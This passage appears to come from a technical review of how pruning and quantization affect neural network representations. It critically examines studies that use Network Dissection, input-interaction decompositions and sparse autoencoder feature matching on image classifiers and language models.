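But a pruned network is often nearly as accurate as its original, like the two VGG-16 networks, whose unshared activations were dispensable. We cannot tell from the direction alone whether a pruning residual contains knowledge, and repeating the AlexNet test wouldn't settle it. Adding xΔ back to g(x) restores the original network's activations exactly, so a classifier on top should recover roughly the original's accuracy. The gain would just be the accuracy lost to pruning, which we already knew.

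A more informative experiment would train several classifiers of the same design on a pruned network that had not been retrained. One would receive the compressed activations x, another the residual xΔ alone, and a third both. A control would receive x and the residual from another photograph chosen at random, so that it had as many inputs as the third classifier but no extra information about the bird.

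If the classifier could identify birds from xΔ alone, the residual would not be pure noise. It might still be redundant, because x may contain the same information and g may have been too simple to extract it. But if x with the correct residual gives better results than x with the random one on photographs that none of the classifiers trained on, the correct residual holds useful information that this kind of classifier could not get from x.

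The results would have to be given for each species as well as on average, since gains in a few species could disappear in an average over 200. Measuring accuracy for each species takes a lot of data. The bird dataset has about 29 test photographs per species, so one changed answer moves that species' accuracy by more than three points. Repeating the experiment over many trained networks would help separate consistent losses from chance.

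Whether a discarded component is useful also depends on the task. In the experiment where g kept the features for six kinds of animal out of 20 kinds of object, removing the residual raised accuracy on the animals at VGG-16's conv4-3 from about 51% to 59.38%. But if the separation worked as intended, the residual contained what the network needed to recognise the other 14 kinds.

*Interpreting and Disentangling Feature Components of Various Complexity from DNNs* (Ren, Liu and colleagues, 2020), a later study that shares one author, Quanshi Zhang, with the study by Liang and colleagues, found damage that pictures of the residual would not have revealed. It split a layer's activations according to how many non-linear layers a separate network needed to compute them from the image. The simple components usually showed the general shape of an object, and the complex ones showed "detailed shape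 and noises". Keeping only the components that needed at most seven non-linear layers made classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 more accurate, so in that case the parts that looked like detail and noise were dispensable.

They also compared a ResNet-32 with a pruned and quantized copy. Components of each complexity made up about the same share of the variance in both networks. But relative to their size, the simple components in the compressed network did less to reduce the training error, and their contribution was more specific to the training images. This was only one network, but the result suggests that examining what is missing can overlook damage to what remains.

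### Counting channels that match human concepts

*Network Dissection* (David Bau and others, 2017) uses a count instead of visual impressions to test whether a channel is active where people have labelled a concept, such as a colour, texture or object. For each channel, it sets a threshold that activations exceed at only 0.5% of positions, and marks the pixels above that threshold. It then divides the number of pixels that are both marked and labelled with the concept by the number that are marked, labelled or both.

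In *Dissecting Pruned Neural Networks*, Frankle and Bau (2019) counted a channel as interpretable if this ratio was above 0.05 for some concept, which is a low threshold. Suppose a channel marks 1,000 pixels, people have labelled 1,000 pixels as wing, and 100 pixels are in both sets. The ratio is 100/1,900, or 0.053, so the channel counts as interpretable even though 90% of the pixels it marks are not on a wing.

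Frankle and Bau applied the test to 2,048 channels in the last group of layers of ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They pruned the network by 20% at a time and repeated the experiment from three sets of starting weights. Accuracy and the number of interpretable channels both held steady until only 16.8% of the weights remained, then declined. As they declined, concepts for objects and scenes were the most likely to disappear. Frankle and Bau concluded that weights that are unnecessary for accuracy are also unnecessary for interpretability.

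Individual channels changed more than the totals show. With 89% of the weights removed, nearly 80% of the originally interpretable channels were still interpretable, and about 70% of those still matched the same concept, so only a little over half of the original channels kept their label. We can't attribute all of this change to pruning, because after each round of pruning Frankle and Bau reset the surviving weights to values from early in training and trained the network again. They point out that this lets the network learn entirely new representations. An unpruned network retrained from the same early point might also have changed many of its labels, but they don't report that comparison.

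*Network Dissection* found that the count depends on how a layer's information is divided among its channels, so it doesn't measure how much information the layer contains either. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), a longer account of the method, reports that real channels are more interpretable than equally powerful random mixtures of them. The count can therefore fall even when a network has lost no information.

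The share of interpretable channels can also rise when the remaining weights are untrained. In *Concept-Monitor*, Khan, Oikarinen and Weng (2023) pruned a ResNet-18 over eight stages, each time resetting the surviving weights to their random starting values. After each reset, before training the network again, they used a related method to label the channels in one layer. The share of interpretable channels rose, although the only change to the starting weights was that more were zero. Many of the new labels were simple ones such as colours. Khan and colleagues suggest that the choice of which weights to remove stores some of what the network learned in training. That may be right, but a measure that rises in a network of otherwise random weights is a poor guide to how much a trained network has learned.

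Later studies of image classifiers disagree about whether concepts survive as long as accuracy does. *Do Sparse Subnetworks Exhibit Cognitively Aligned Attention?* (2025) reports that aggressive pruning merged dissimilar visual patterns into single concepts while accuracy held, which contradicts Frankle and Bau's conclusion. But those concepts were judged by eye, so the finding has the same weakness as the observation at 93.3%.

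Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Pruning Benefit Vision Representations?*, used a numerical score instead. They made heat maps of the pixels that most influenced a prediction and measured how much of the heat fell inside the object's outline. As they pruned and retrained two ResNets, the scores stayed level or rose while accuracy fell. In one example, though, the map deteriorated while the predicted class stayed correct. For vision transformers, the scores mostly fell along with accuracy. A tidy heat map therefore doesn't guarantee that a pruned network still classifies well.

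Ghosh and Batmanghelich (2023), in *Exploring the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis with Explainability Methods*, object that Frankle and Bau did not check whether a pruned network still uses the same concepts to distinguish classes. They pruned a ResNet trained on the 200 bird species, predicted attributes such as bill shape from its activations, and fitted a simple classifier to predict the species from those attributes. For the house sparrow, the three most heavily weighted attributes were at first a grey breast, black upperparts and a brown primary colour. With 23% of the weights left, they were a grey breast, a notched tail and a cone-shaped bill.

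Such lists can change for minor reasons, because many attributes occur together and the classifier can swap one for another with little loss. The network's accuracy had also fallen from 84.8% to 48% with about 28% of the weights left, so this experiment does not show that concepts change while accuracy holds steady.

The simple classifier's accuracy fell much less, from 75.7% to 66%. It used only attributes predicted from the pruned network's activations, yet it identified far more birds than the network did. It had an advantage, since Ghosh and Batmanghelich fitted it afresh and used human labels for the attributes. Even so, the activations must still have contained a lot of information about species that the network's final step failed to use.

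## Which input interactions pruning removes

Information in a network's activations affects its answers only if later layers use it. Researchers can find out what the answers depend on by covering parts of an input and recording how the output changes. For example, if a bird classifier is confident only when both the beak and the wing are visible, its answer depends on the combination. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used this approach in *How Does Parameter Pruning Reshape DNN Representations?* to study which combinations stop affecting the output as pruning increases. They concluded that pruning first removes complicated combinations, which act like noise, and that accuracy falls once pruning starts to remove simple ones.

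### Writing an output as a sum of interactions

The method breaks down a single number, which for a classifier is

$$v(x)=\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

where p is the probability that the network gives to the correct label. The number is zero when p is 50% and rises with the network's confidence. For a language model, p is the probability of a particular next word.

To cover a part of the input, researchers replace it with a baseline value, such as its average over many inputs. Suppose a photograph has only two parts, a beak and a wing, and we run the network on all four versions:

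| Visible parts | Probability of the correct label | v |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12% | −2.0 |
| Beak | 27% | −1.0 |
| Wing | 18% | −1.5 |
| Beak and wing | 73% | 1.0 |

Revealing the beak alone raises v by 1.0, and revealing the wing alone raises it by 0.5. If the two parts acted separately, revealing both would raise v by 1.5, to −0.5. It actually rises to 1.0, so the combination adds another 1.5. This extra amount is the effect of an AND interaction, which appears only when every part in the set is visible.

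For any set S of parts, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Generalization Power of a DNN Using Interactive Concepts*, compute the effect with a formula that John Harsanyi published in 1963 for cooperative games:

$$I(S)=\sum_{T\subseteq S}(-1)^{|S|-|T|}\,v(x_T)$$

T runs over all subsets of S, including the empty set and S itself. x_T is the input with only the parts in T visible, and the bars denote the number of parts in a set. For the beak and wing, the formula gives 1.0 − (−1.0) − (−1.5) + (−2.0) = 1.5. The baseline of −2.0 and the three effects (1.0, 0.5 and 1.5) add up to 1.0, the output for the whole photograph.

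Some networks need only one of several clues. Suppose v is −2.0 with everything covered and 1.0 with the beak, the wing or both visible. With AND interactions, the beak adds 3.0, the wing adds 3.0, and the pair subtracts 3.0 so that the same evidence isn't counted twice. A single OR interaction, which adds 3.0 when at least one of the two parts is visible, describes the same outputs more simply. Li and colleagues therefore split each output into an AND portion and an OR portion, and choose the split that minimizes the sum of the absolute effects.

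The resulting sum reproduces the output for every covered version of the input. The formula guarantees this for any function, even a network with random weights. Both descriptions of the beak-or-wing network also match its output, although they contain different interactions. *Defining and Extracting generalizable interaction primitives from DNNs* (2024), which developed the extraction method that Li and colleagues use, acknowledges that the match is "not the ultimate guarantee" that the extracted interactions are faithful to the network. A stronger reason to take the interactions seriously is that only a few seem to matter in a trained network. With ten parts there are 1,023 possible AND interactions and as many OR interactions, but Li and colleagues usually found that only 50 to 150 noticeably affected the output for a given input.

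The experiments used ten parts per input because the number of versions of the input with different parts covered doubles with each part added, and ten parts already require 1,024 versions. For images, the parts were patches of an early layer's activations, chosen for their influence on the output. For language models, they were words in a sentence. In one example, the words "create", "magnetic" and "around" formed an interaction that added 1.88 to the output for the next word, "conductors".

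The order of an interaction is the number of parts in it. Li and colleagues call orders 1 to 3 low and orders 4 to 10 high. Order does not measure how hard something is for a person to recognise. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, people recognise a small ball and a large ball equally easily, but the large ball covers more of the picture, so a network may need a higher-order interaction to check that it is all the same colour.

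### What disappears as pruning increases

An interaction is preserved if it has a noticeable effect with the same sign in both the original and the compressed network. It is removed if the original has it but the compressed network lacks it or has it with the opposite sign. Any interaction in the compressed network that is not preserved counts as emerged.

Li and colleagues weight each interaction by the size of its effect in the original network. If the low-order effects were 3.0, 1.0 and −1.0, and pruning removed only the last, the preserved share would be 4.0/5.0, or 0.8. This share doesn't measure how much the remaining effects shrink. If the effect of 3.0 fell to 0.3 but was large enough to count, the share would still be 0.8.

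They trained two image classifiers, ResNet-56 and VGG-19, on CIFAR-10 and pruned them with DepGraph, a structured method that accounts for which parts of a network depend on one another. They did not retrain the networks afterwards, so the interactions that remained had not been relearned. They describe three phases, and the table gives their results at the end of each of the first two.

| | End of first phase | End of second phase |
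|---|---|---|
| Parameters removed, ResNet-56 | 14.6% | 39.7% |
| Parameters removed, VGG-19 | 59.8% | 77.4% |
| Accuracy | about 92% | about 10% |
| Low-order strength preserved | 0.82 | 0.1 |
| High-order strength preserved | 0.3 | 0.01 |
| Offsetting ratio κ | 0.96 | 0.75 |

An accuracy of 10% is no better than guessing. In the third phase, Li and colleagues pruned up to 50.2% of ResNet-56 and 99.2% of VGG-19, but little changed because few interactions remained.

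The offsetting ratio κ measures how far the removed effects cancel one another:

$$\kappa = 1-\frac{\left|\text{sum of the removed effects}\right|}{\text{sum of their absolute values}}$$

If pruning removes effects of +1.0 and −0.9, their sum is 0.1 and their absolute values add up to 1.9, so κ is 1 − 0.1/1.9, or about 0.95. If both effects were positive, κ would be zero. A κ of 0.96 means that the removed effects nearly cancelled, leaving a net change of 4% of the sum of their absolute values.

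### Removing one module at a time

Li and colleagues also tested ten larger networks: three ResNets, three vision transformers and four language models with seven or eight billion weights. They either skipped one block of layers or deleted a random 3% to 15% of the hidden dimensions throughout the network. They called a module sensitive if removing it raised the test loss by more than a threshold, and compared the interactions that disappeared.

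| | Insensitive modules | Sensitive modules |
|---|---|---|
| Low-order strength preserved | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| High-order strength preserved | 0.15 | 0.1 |
| κ | 0.92 | 0.8 |
| Generalisable strength removed | 0.1 | 0.35 |

An interaction is generalisable if a second network shares it with the same sign. The loss of high-order interactions was almost as severe for insensitive modules as for sensitive ones, but the loss of low-order interactions was about twice as large for sensitive modules. This supports the claim that performance depends more on low-order interactions than on high-order ones.

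However, removing an insensitive module was not always harmless. The threshold for counting a module as insensitive ranged from 0.25 to 1.00 across networks. For LLaMA-3.1-8B it was 1.00, and since perplexity grows exponentially with this loss, removing an insensitive module could multiply perplexity by up to 2.7. Kurz and colleagues found a large loss of recalled facts with a smaller rise in perplexity. The results therefore show that removing some modules does more damage than removing others, but not that high-order interactions are dispensable.

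### Whether the removed interactions are noise

Li and colleagues describe the removed high-order interactions as noise because they cancel out and other networks rarely share them. Other studies by the same group, led by Quanshi Zhang, fit this description. Zhou and colleagues found that high-order interactions were more likely to change sign when they altered an image slightly to mislead the network. When they trained networks on data with up to 30% of the labels wrong, more wrong labels led to stronger high-order interactions.

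Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *Revisiting Generalization Power of a DNN in Terms of Symbolic Interactions* that networks with random starting weights have mostly middle-order interactions, and that training at first removes them. Random effects should produce this pattern, because ten parts of an input form 252 sets of five but only ten sets of one. When Cheng and colleagues continued training until the networks overfitted, similar interactions reappeared, which they attribute to the fitting of a few hard images. A distribution that peaks at middle orders could therefore indicate either random noise or narrow knowledge, in the form of memorised details of particular images.

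The values of κ are weaker evidence of noise than they seem, because they partly follow from the arithmetic. All the effects add up to the output, so if pruning hardly changes the output for an image, the removed effects must either cancel or be offset by other changes, such as emerged interactions. When pruning has removed nearly everything, the removed effects must add up to nearly the whole difference between the original network's outputs for the intact image and the fully covered one. That difference is large for an image that the original classified confidently, so κ has to be lower. We would therefore roughly expect κ to be high while accuracy holds and lower after accuracy collapses, whether or not the removed interactions were noise.

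Cancellation also depends on which parts are visible. Suppose the original network has an interaction of +1.0 between the beak, wing, tail and leg, and another of −0.9 between the beak, wing, tail and crest. Removing both lowers the output for a complete bird by only 0.1. If a leaf covers the crest, the second interaction has no effect even in the original network, so removing both lowers the output by 1.0. Interactions that cancel when the whole bird is visible can therefore matter when part of it is hidden. Accuracy on photographs of complete birds would not reveal this loss.

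Even a small net change can change the answer in a borderline case. In a problem with two classes, a network with v = 0.05 gives the correct label a probability of 51%. If pruning lowers v by 0.1, the probability falls to 49% and the network gives the wrong answer. Such cases may be unevenly spread over the inputs. In *Randomness of Low-Layer Parameters Determines Confusing Samples in Terms of Interaction Representations*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) found that the high-order, mutually cancelling interactions that appear during overfitting are concentrated in a small set of training images. These images overlapped considerably with those that had the highest loss. Pruning might therefore remove many high-order interactions and change the answers on a few difficult images while leaving most images unaffected. Li and colleagues averaged their results over 100 inputs per network, so they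 could easily have missed this.

He, Zhang and colleagues (2025, *Technical Report*) test whether interactions are generalisable by training a second network on the test images. If an interaction in the first network also has a noticeable effect with the same sign in the second, they treat it as a real pattern in the test data. This assumes that the second network has learned the patterns in those images and not its own accidental ones.

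Li and colleagues adopted this definition, but retraining large models on test data was impractical, so they chose existing or independently trained models as the second network. They used ResNet-56 and VGG-19 as references for each other and paired Qwen-2.5-7B with a DeepSeek model. Their results measure whether two networks agree on an interaction, not whether it carries over to unseen data. ResNet-56 and VGG-19 learned from the same dataset, so they may share a misleading shortcut, such as associating a blue background with aeroplanes.

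A useful interaction may also exist in only one network. Zhang and colleagues found that the cancelling interactions can appear on entirely different sets of images in networks with similar accuracy. If the original network relies on such an interaction to classify a hard image, the reference network will probably lack it, and the test will label it non-generalisable.

Random errors in a pruned network's outputs could also make high-order interactions disappear first, because the formula for an interaction of order m combines the errors of 2ᵐ outputs. Suppose pruning shifts each output by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.1, independently for each covered version of the image. The error in the interaction then has a standard deviation of 0.2 at order 2 and 0.8 at order 6. High-order interactions would therefore change sign more often, and so count as removed, even if pruning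 did not target complex interactions.

Real errors are probably similar for similar versions of an image, and shared errors mostly cancel in the formula, so this calculation overstates the problem. Li and colleagues acknowledge that small noise in the output can greatly affect high-order interactions. To reduce this effect, they allow each output to shift by up to 2% of the difference between the outputs for the intact and fully covered input. They also extract interactions from the original and compressed networks together, using a method that favours shared interactions. These precautions help, but they don't show how many high-order interactions would disappear if pruning merely added random error to the outputs. A network whose weights had been randomly disturbed, just enough to change accuracy as little as pruning did, would provide a baseline.

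*Layerwise Change of Knowledge in Neural Networks* (2024) tests a different explanation for the fragility, that high-order interactions collect more noise because they involve more parts of the input. It rejects this explanation because the ratio of noise to signal was about the same at every order. But the test added noise to the input, so it doesn't show how much error pruning adds to the output.

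In the first phase, pruning also removed interactions that carried 18% of the low-order strength, although accuracy held steady. For insensitive modules, the figure was 30%. Average performance therefore doesn't depend on every low-order interaction. Some may be redundant, and others may matter only for inputs that the test set rarely includes. Li and colleagues report that the first phase left generalisable interactions largely unaffected, which suggests that most of the lost low-order interactions were also absent from the reference network.

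A high-order interaction can be signal rather than noise. Zhou and colleagues trained a small network on ten binary inputs to output 1 when every input in a chosen set was on and 0 otherwise. If the set has many members, the correct solution is a single high-order interaction. The network tended to learn simpler, incorrect interactions first and remove them later. Removing the high-order interaction from the trained network would delete the function it was trained to compute. Classifying CIFAR-10 images may require few such interactions, but we can't assume the same for a language model that has to combine many conditions in a long prompt.

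Heavier pruning removes more low-order interactions and also lowers accuracy, but this doesn't establish that losing those interactions causes the drop in accuracy. An interaction describes how outputs change, so an engineer cannot delete one from the network and leave everything else unchanged. Emerged interactions could also contribute to the drop, and Li and colleagues don't report their strength separately.

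In one experiment, the researchers intervened by training pairs of networks on TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs, and penalising interactions that the two networks did not share. VGG-16 and AlexNet trained this way kept their accuracy at higher levels of pruning than the same designs trained without the penalty. The result fits the researchers' account, because networks trained with the penalty should have fewer dispensable interactions and more shared ones. But the penalty may have made the networks more robust in other ways, and the researchers did not compare it with other penalties that discourage overfitting.

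Pruning can remove most of the measured strength of an image classifier's high-order interactions with little effect on its average accuracy. Much of what disappears may be noise, but the tests cannot distinguish noise from patterns that only one network uses, patterns that matter only when part of an image is out of view, or patterns that help with a few hard inputs.

### An earlier result on complexity

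In 2020, Ren and colleagues found that simple and complex components made up about the same shares of a ResNet-32's activations after compression as before. This seems to conflict with the results of Li and colleagues, since we might expect the complex components to shrink if pruning removes complicated patterns first.

But the two studies measure complexity differently. Li and colleagues count the parts of the input that act together, whereas Ren and colleagues count non-linear layers. Ren's team trained networks with 4, 7, 13 and more such layers to reproduce the same activations, and treated what each deeper network added as the next component.

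The order of an interaction need not match the number of non-linear layers needed to compute it. Suppose ten units each output 1 when a different part of a bird is visible and 0 otherwise. A single ReLU can detect all ten parts together by summing the outputs and subtracting 9, which gives a positive result only when every part is visible. This interaction has order 10 but needs only one more non-linear layer. A network may also need many layers to recognise an eye within a single patch, which would be an interaction of order 1. Pruning could therefore remove high-order interactions without reducing the share of components that need many layers.

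The two studies also differ in retraining. Li and colleagues measured the damage before any retraining, whereas Ren and colleagues alternated pruning and retraining 300 times, retrained the weights for another 100 passes through the training images, and then quantized the network. Ren's networks could therefore have relearned any complex components that pruning removed. One of them, a ResNet-32, kept about 17% of its weights. Accuracy rose after compression by 0.4 to 4.0 percentage points in all seven networks for which they report it. These networks were trained on only 500 to 5,000 images, so the originals may have overfitted.

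The distribution can also stay the same even though the components have changed. If pruning destroys a complex component that accounts for 5% of the variance, and retraining creates another of the same size, the total for complex components does not change. Li and colleagues match each interaction with its counterpart in the original network, so they would count the first component as removed and the second as emerged.

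The studies are compatible in what they report about features that networks share. Ren and colleagues call a component reliable to the extent that other networks trained on the same task share it, up to a linear transformation. They found that compression did not change this reliability. Li and colleagues similarly found that light pruning left most of the shared interactions in place. Both measures rely on agreement between networks, so neither would detect the loss of something useful that only the original network had learned.

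## Which sparse autoencoder features survive

Covering parts of an input shows what a network's answers depend on, but not what its intermediate layers represent. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) let researchers list what a layer represents, one feature at a time. Ideally, each feature responds to something a person can name. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) describes one that responds to comparative adjectives and adverbs, often followed by "than". If the original network has a feature like this and the compressed one doesn't, we can describe the loss in words.

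### How an SAE breaks down activations

Researchers who study compression usually apply SAEs to the residual stream, the running list of numbers in a language model to which each layer adds its output. (Despite the name, it has nothing to do with the residual component.) If x is that list for one token, the SAE computes

$$z=\sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat{x}=W_{\text{dec}}\,z+b_{\text{dec}}$$

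The encoder produces one number for each feature, and the function σ sets most of these numbers to zero. The decoder then multiplies each remaining number by that feature's direction, a column of the matrix W_dec, and adds the results. Training brings the reconstruction x̂ as close as possible to x while keeping few features active. Some SAEs keep few features active by penalizing the size of z. A TopK SAE instead keeps the k largest numbers and sets the rest to zero.

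The dictionary has many more features than the activation vector x has numbers. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) trained TopK SAEs on Gemma 3 1B, a small Google language model whose residual stream has 1,152 numbers. Each dictionary had 9,216 features, of which 64 could be active on any one token.

### Two ways to compare the networks

Borobia and colleagues trained one SAE on the original network and another on the compressed network, then looked for features that pointed in the same direction in both. They measured this by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. They counted a feature as surviving if it and a feature in the other SAE were each other's closest match, with a similarity of at least 0.7. The threshold has to be fairly high because weaker matches can be misleading. Ghosh and colleagues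 describe two matched features with a similarity between 0.4 and 0.6, one of which responded to medical topics and the other to mathematical expressions and code.

The alternative is to train an SAE on the original network only, freeze it, and apply it to both networks as they process the same text. Researchers can then compare when each feature is active in the two networks. This avoids variation from training a second SAE, but it assumes that the compressed network still represents each feature in the same direction. *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili, 2025) found that an SAE trained on the original network could be used to interpret a compressed network almost as well as an SAE trained on the compressed network itself.

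### Rare and frequent features under pruning

Borobia and colleagues pruned three language models, Gemma 3 1B, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, without retraining them. They sorted each original network's features into fifths by how often they were active. The table shows the percentage that survived in several of their experiments, along with the perplexity before and after pruning.

| Network and pruning | Perplexity | All features | Rarest fifth | Most frequent fifth |
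|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B, magnitude, 30% | 64 → 333 | 52.1 | 76.0 | 14.6 |
| Gemma 3 1B, Wanda, 30% | 64 → 822 | 66.9 | 85.2 | 35.1 |
| Gemma 3 1B, Wanda, 50% | 64 → 34,020 | 30.6 | 65.2 | 0.6 |
| Gemma 2 2B, magnitude, 30% | 410 → 2,359 | 21.3 | 26.5 | 13.0 |
| Gemma 2 2B, Wanda, 30% | 410 → 489 | 79.4 | 86.7 | 55.0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, magnitude, 50% | 18 → 2,583 | 51.1 | 77.2 | 1.5 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, Wanda, 50% | 18 → 53 | 71.1 | 91.3 | 22.9 |

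Rare features survived more often than frequent ones in every row. In 11 of the 17 experiments where Borobia and colleagues checked this, survival fell at each step from the rarest fifth of features to the most frequent. They suggest that frequent features carry generic information, such as common grammatical patterns, and share many weights, so removing weights almost anywhere disturbs them. In their account, rare features depend on more specific sets of weights, which pruning is less likely to hit all at once.

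If this is right, pruning tends to spare specialised knowledge, which is the opposite of what the perturbation energy formula might suggest. But two results in the table are reasons for caution. At 30% sparsity in Gemma 3, Wanda kept more features than magnitude pruning did, even though perplexity was more than twice as high after Wanda pruning. After magnitude pruning at 50%, Llama could hardly predict text, yet more than three-quarters of its rarest features counted as surviving. The network may still have had those features but been unable to use them, or the matching rule may be too loose.

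Borobia and colleagues also tested whether surviving features matter more to the output. They took the 100 features with the best matches and the 100 with the worst. For each one, they set the feature to zero in the SAE's reconstruction, put the reconstruction back into the network, and measured the change in the predicted next-token probabilities using KL divergence, which is zero when the probabilities don't change. In the original Gemma 3, the KL divergence averaged 0.695 for the features that survived best and 0.696 for those that survived worst. The two groups differed by at most 1.2% in any network, so Borobia and colleagues concluded that survival does not predict importance.

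Reconstruction error may be a simpler explanation for the near-equality. The SAE's reconstruction misses 36.7% of the variance, so putting it into the network changes the output even if no feature is set to zero. Removing a feature often does very little, because with 64 of 9,216 features active on each token, the average feature is active on fewer than two tokens in a 256-token prompt. If Borobia and colleagues compared the result with the unmodified network's output, as their description suggests, most of the 0.695 could be reconstruction error, which would be about the same for both groups. Comparing reconstructions with and without the feature would remove this error. Until someone does that, the experiment is weak evidence about how much either group of features matters.

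### The problem of the random seed

An SAE starts from random weights determined by a number called the seed. When Borobia and colleagues trained several SAEs with different seeds on the same network, only 1.1% to 3.9% of the features matched under their rule. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found better agreement, but still only 30%, for an SAE with about 131,000 features trained on part of Llama 3 8B. They also found that TopK SAEs depend more on the seed than SAEs that use ReLU and a penalty.

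This is partly because the same activations can have several equally good descriptions, just as we can give a position on a map by its distance north and east or by its distance northeast and northwest. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found that features that changed from seed to seed were concentrated in small groups of directions, and that these groups recurred across seeds.

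The amount of training text also matters. Ghosh and colleagues compared SAEs trained on small amounts of text with one trained on 500 million tokens, using activations from Gemma 2 2B. For BatchTopK, a variant of TopK, 2.2% of features matched closely when the SAE with less training text had 5 million tokens, compared with 28.9% when it had 50 million. Borobia and colleagues trained their SAEs on 1.5 million tokens.

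This makes their survival rates puzzling. Two SAEs trained on the same network from different seeds agreed on less than 4% of features, but an SAE trained on the original Gemma 3 and one trained on a pruned copy agreed on as many as 83.9%. Borobia and colleagues treat the agreement between seeds as a floor, and argue that survival rates 18 to 29 times higher must reflect real effects of pruning. But pruning cannot explain the higher agreement, because it only makes the network less like the original. If the SAEs had started from unrelated weights, we would expect only a few percent of features to match even without pruning.

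The most likely explanation is that the two SAEs started from the same weights. This is an inference from Borobia and colleagues' numbers. They use seed 0 as the reference for comparisons between networks, but they do not say whether the SAEs for the original and pruned networks had identical starting weights or discuss what would follow if they did.

Starting both SAEs from the same weights removes one source of variation, but it could make rare features look more resilient than they are. In a TopK SAE, a feature's direction changes mainly on tokens that activate it, so a rarely active feature gets fewer updates and may finish training close to where it began. If its counterpart in the other SAE also hardly moved, the two would match even if neither had learned much about its network.

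Suppose training turns each copy of a feature 30 degrees away from their shared starting direction, and the two turns are unrelated. The cosine similarity between the copies is then cos²(30°), or 0.75, which is enough for a match. If each copy turns 40 degrees, the similarity is 0.59 and the feature counts as lost. Frequent features, which get more updates, would tend to turn further and fail to match more often, even if pruning had damaged rare and frequent features equally.

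Gerasimov and colleagues' results fit this explanation. They found that the features that failed to recur across seeds were mostly rare ones that responded to the surface form of the text, and each had little effect on the network's predictions. Rare features were therefore less likely than frequent ones to match when the starting weights differed, the reverse of what Borobia and colleagues found.

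However, SAEs with the same starting weights do not always learn matching features. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues print, the matched features have the same index number in both dictionaries, which is very unlikely by chance and suggests that their SAEs also shared starting weights. Yet only 28.4% of the features in that type of SAE, which uses ReLU, matched closely at 5 million tokens. The larger SAE had seen far more text than any that Borobia and colleagues trained, so its features had more opportunity to change.

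Borobia and colleagues could test the explanation directly by measuring how far each feature moved from its starting direction. They could also train two SAEs on the original network from the same starting weights but with different text. If rare features still matched much more often than frequent ones, pruning could not be the reason for the difference.

### What rounding does to features

Duan (2026), in *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*, avoided the seed problem by using a single frozen SAE for each of two language models, Gemma 2 2B and the much smaller Pythia-70M. Duan quantized the weights to evenly spaced values, choosing the spacing separately for each output of a layer. At 7 bits, there are 63 possible values on either side of zero.

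For each feature, Duan recorded its activation on the same tokens in the original and compressed networks and calculated the correlation between the two. A feature survived if the correlation was above 0.9, was degraded if it was between 0.5 and 0.9, and damaged if it was below 0.5. Duan included only features that were active on more than 0.1% of tokens in the original network. The table gives the results as percentages.

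| Bits | Gemma: change in perplexity | Gemma: survived | Gemma: degraded | Gemma: damaged | Pythia: survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | +2.6 | 99.1 | 0.9 | 0.0 | 98.3 |
| 7 | −5.6 | 81.3 | 18.7 | 0.0 | 86.3 |
| 6 | +4.0 | 51.3 | 48.7 | 0.0 | 62.4 |
| 5 | +17.7 | 27.7 | 66.4 | 5.9 | 38.0 |
| 4 | +46.1 | 12.4 | 32.9 | 54.7 | 14.5 |

At 7 bits, Gemma's perplexity improved even though almost a fifth of the features had degraded. At 6 bits, nearly half of the features had degraded but none fell below the threshold for damage, and perplexity was only 4% worse. The degraded features still tended to be active on the same tokens, but less reliably.

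The survival rate depends on the threshold Duan chose. At 6 bits, Gemma's median correlation was 0.903, so any threshold near 0.9 would split its features roughly in half. For Pythia at 6 bits, lowering the threshold to 0.8 raises survival from 62.4% to 80.1%, and raising it to 0.95 lowers survival to 44.4%. The choice of layer matters even more. When Duan repeated the Pythia test two layers earlier, 99.95% of features survived at 6 bits. The 62.4% and 99.95% figures describe the same compressed network, so neither can be taken as the share of the network's knowledge that survived.

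The improvement in perplexity also needs careful interpretation, because the original network's perplexity was extremely high, at 458.5. Duan had split the text for Gemma into blocks of 256 tokens and made the network start each block with no earlier context. When Duan repeated the measurement with a sliding window of 2,048 tokens, which gave the network earlier text to use, the original network's perplexity fell to 46.4. Rounding still improved it, by 6.5% at 7 bits and 3.5% at 6 bits. The improvement at 7 bits also appeared in five separate samples of text, so it was not a fluke of sampling.

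Even 46.4 is a high perplexity, though. On the same collection of text, Borobia and colleagues measured 17.7 for the smaller Llama 3.2 1B, although perplexities are not strictly comparable between networks that divide text into tokens differently. Gemma may not have been working properly in these tests even before compression, in which case rounding may have improved its perplexity by partly offsetting another problem. Duan suggests that rounding could act as mild regularisation, a change that stops a network from fitting its training data too closely, but does not establish this. It is safer to conclude that perplexity can stay about the same while many features become blurred.

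### Why weak features suffer

Duan found that the best single predictor of a feature's survival was its peak activation, the highest value it reached in the original network. At 6 bits, 5% of the quarter of Gemma's features with the lowest peaks survived, compared with 92% of the quarter with the highest. A simple classifier that used four statistics from the original network, including peak activation and rarity, ranked a surviving feature above a non-surviving one 97% of the time.

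Duan's explanation is that compression adds a disturbance to the activations, and weak features are more easily drowned out by it. If a feature's activation has a standard deviation s and compression adds unrelated noise with a standard deviation n, the correlation is

$$c=\frac{s}{\sqrt{s^2+n^2}}$$

A feature that varies three times as much as the noise has a correlation of 0.95 and survives. One that varies as much as the noise has a correlation of 0.71 and counts as degraded, and one that varies half as much has a correlation of 0.45 and counts as damaged. On this account, survival depends on the strength of a feature's signal, not on what the feature means or whether the network needs it.

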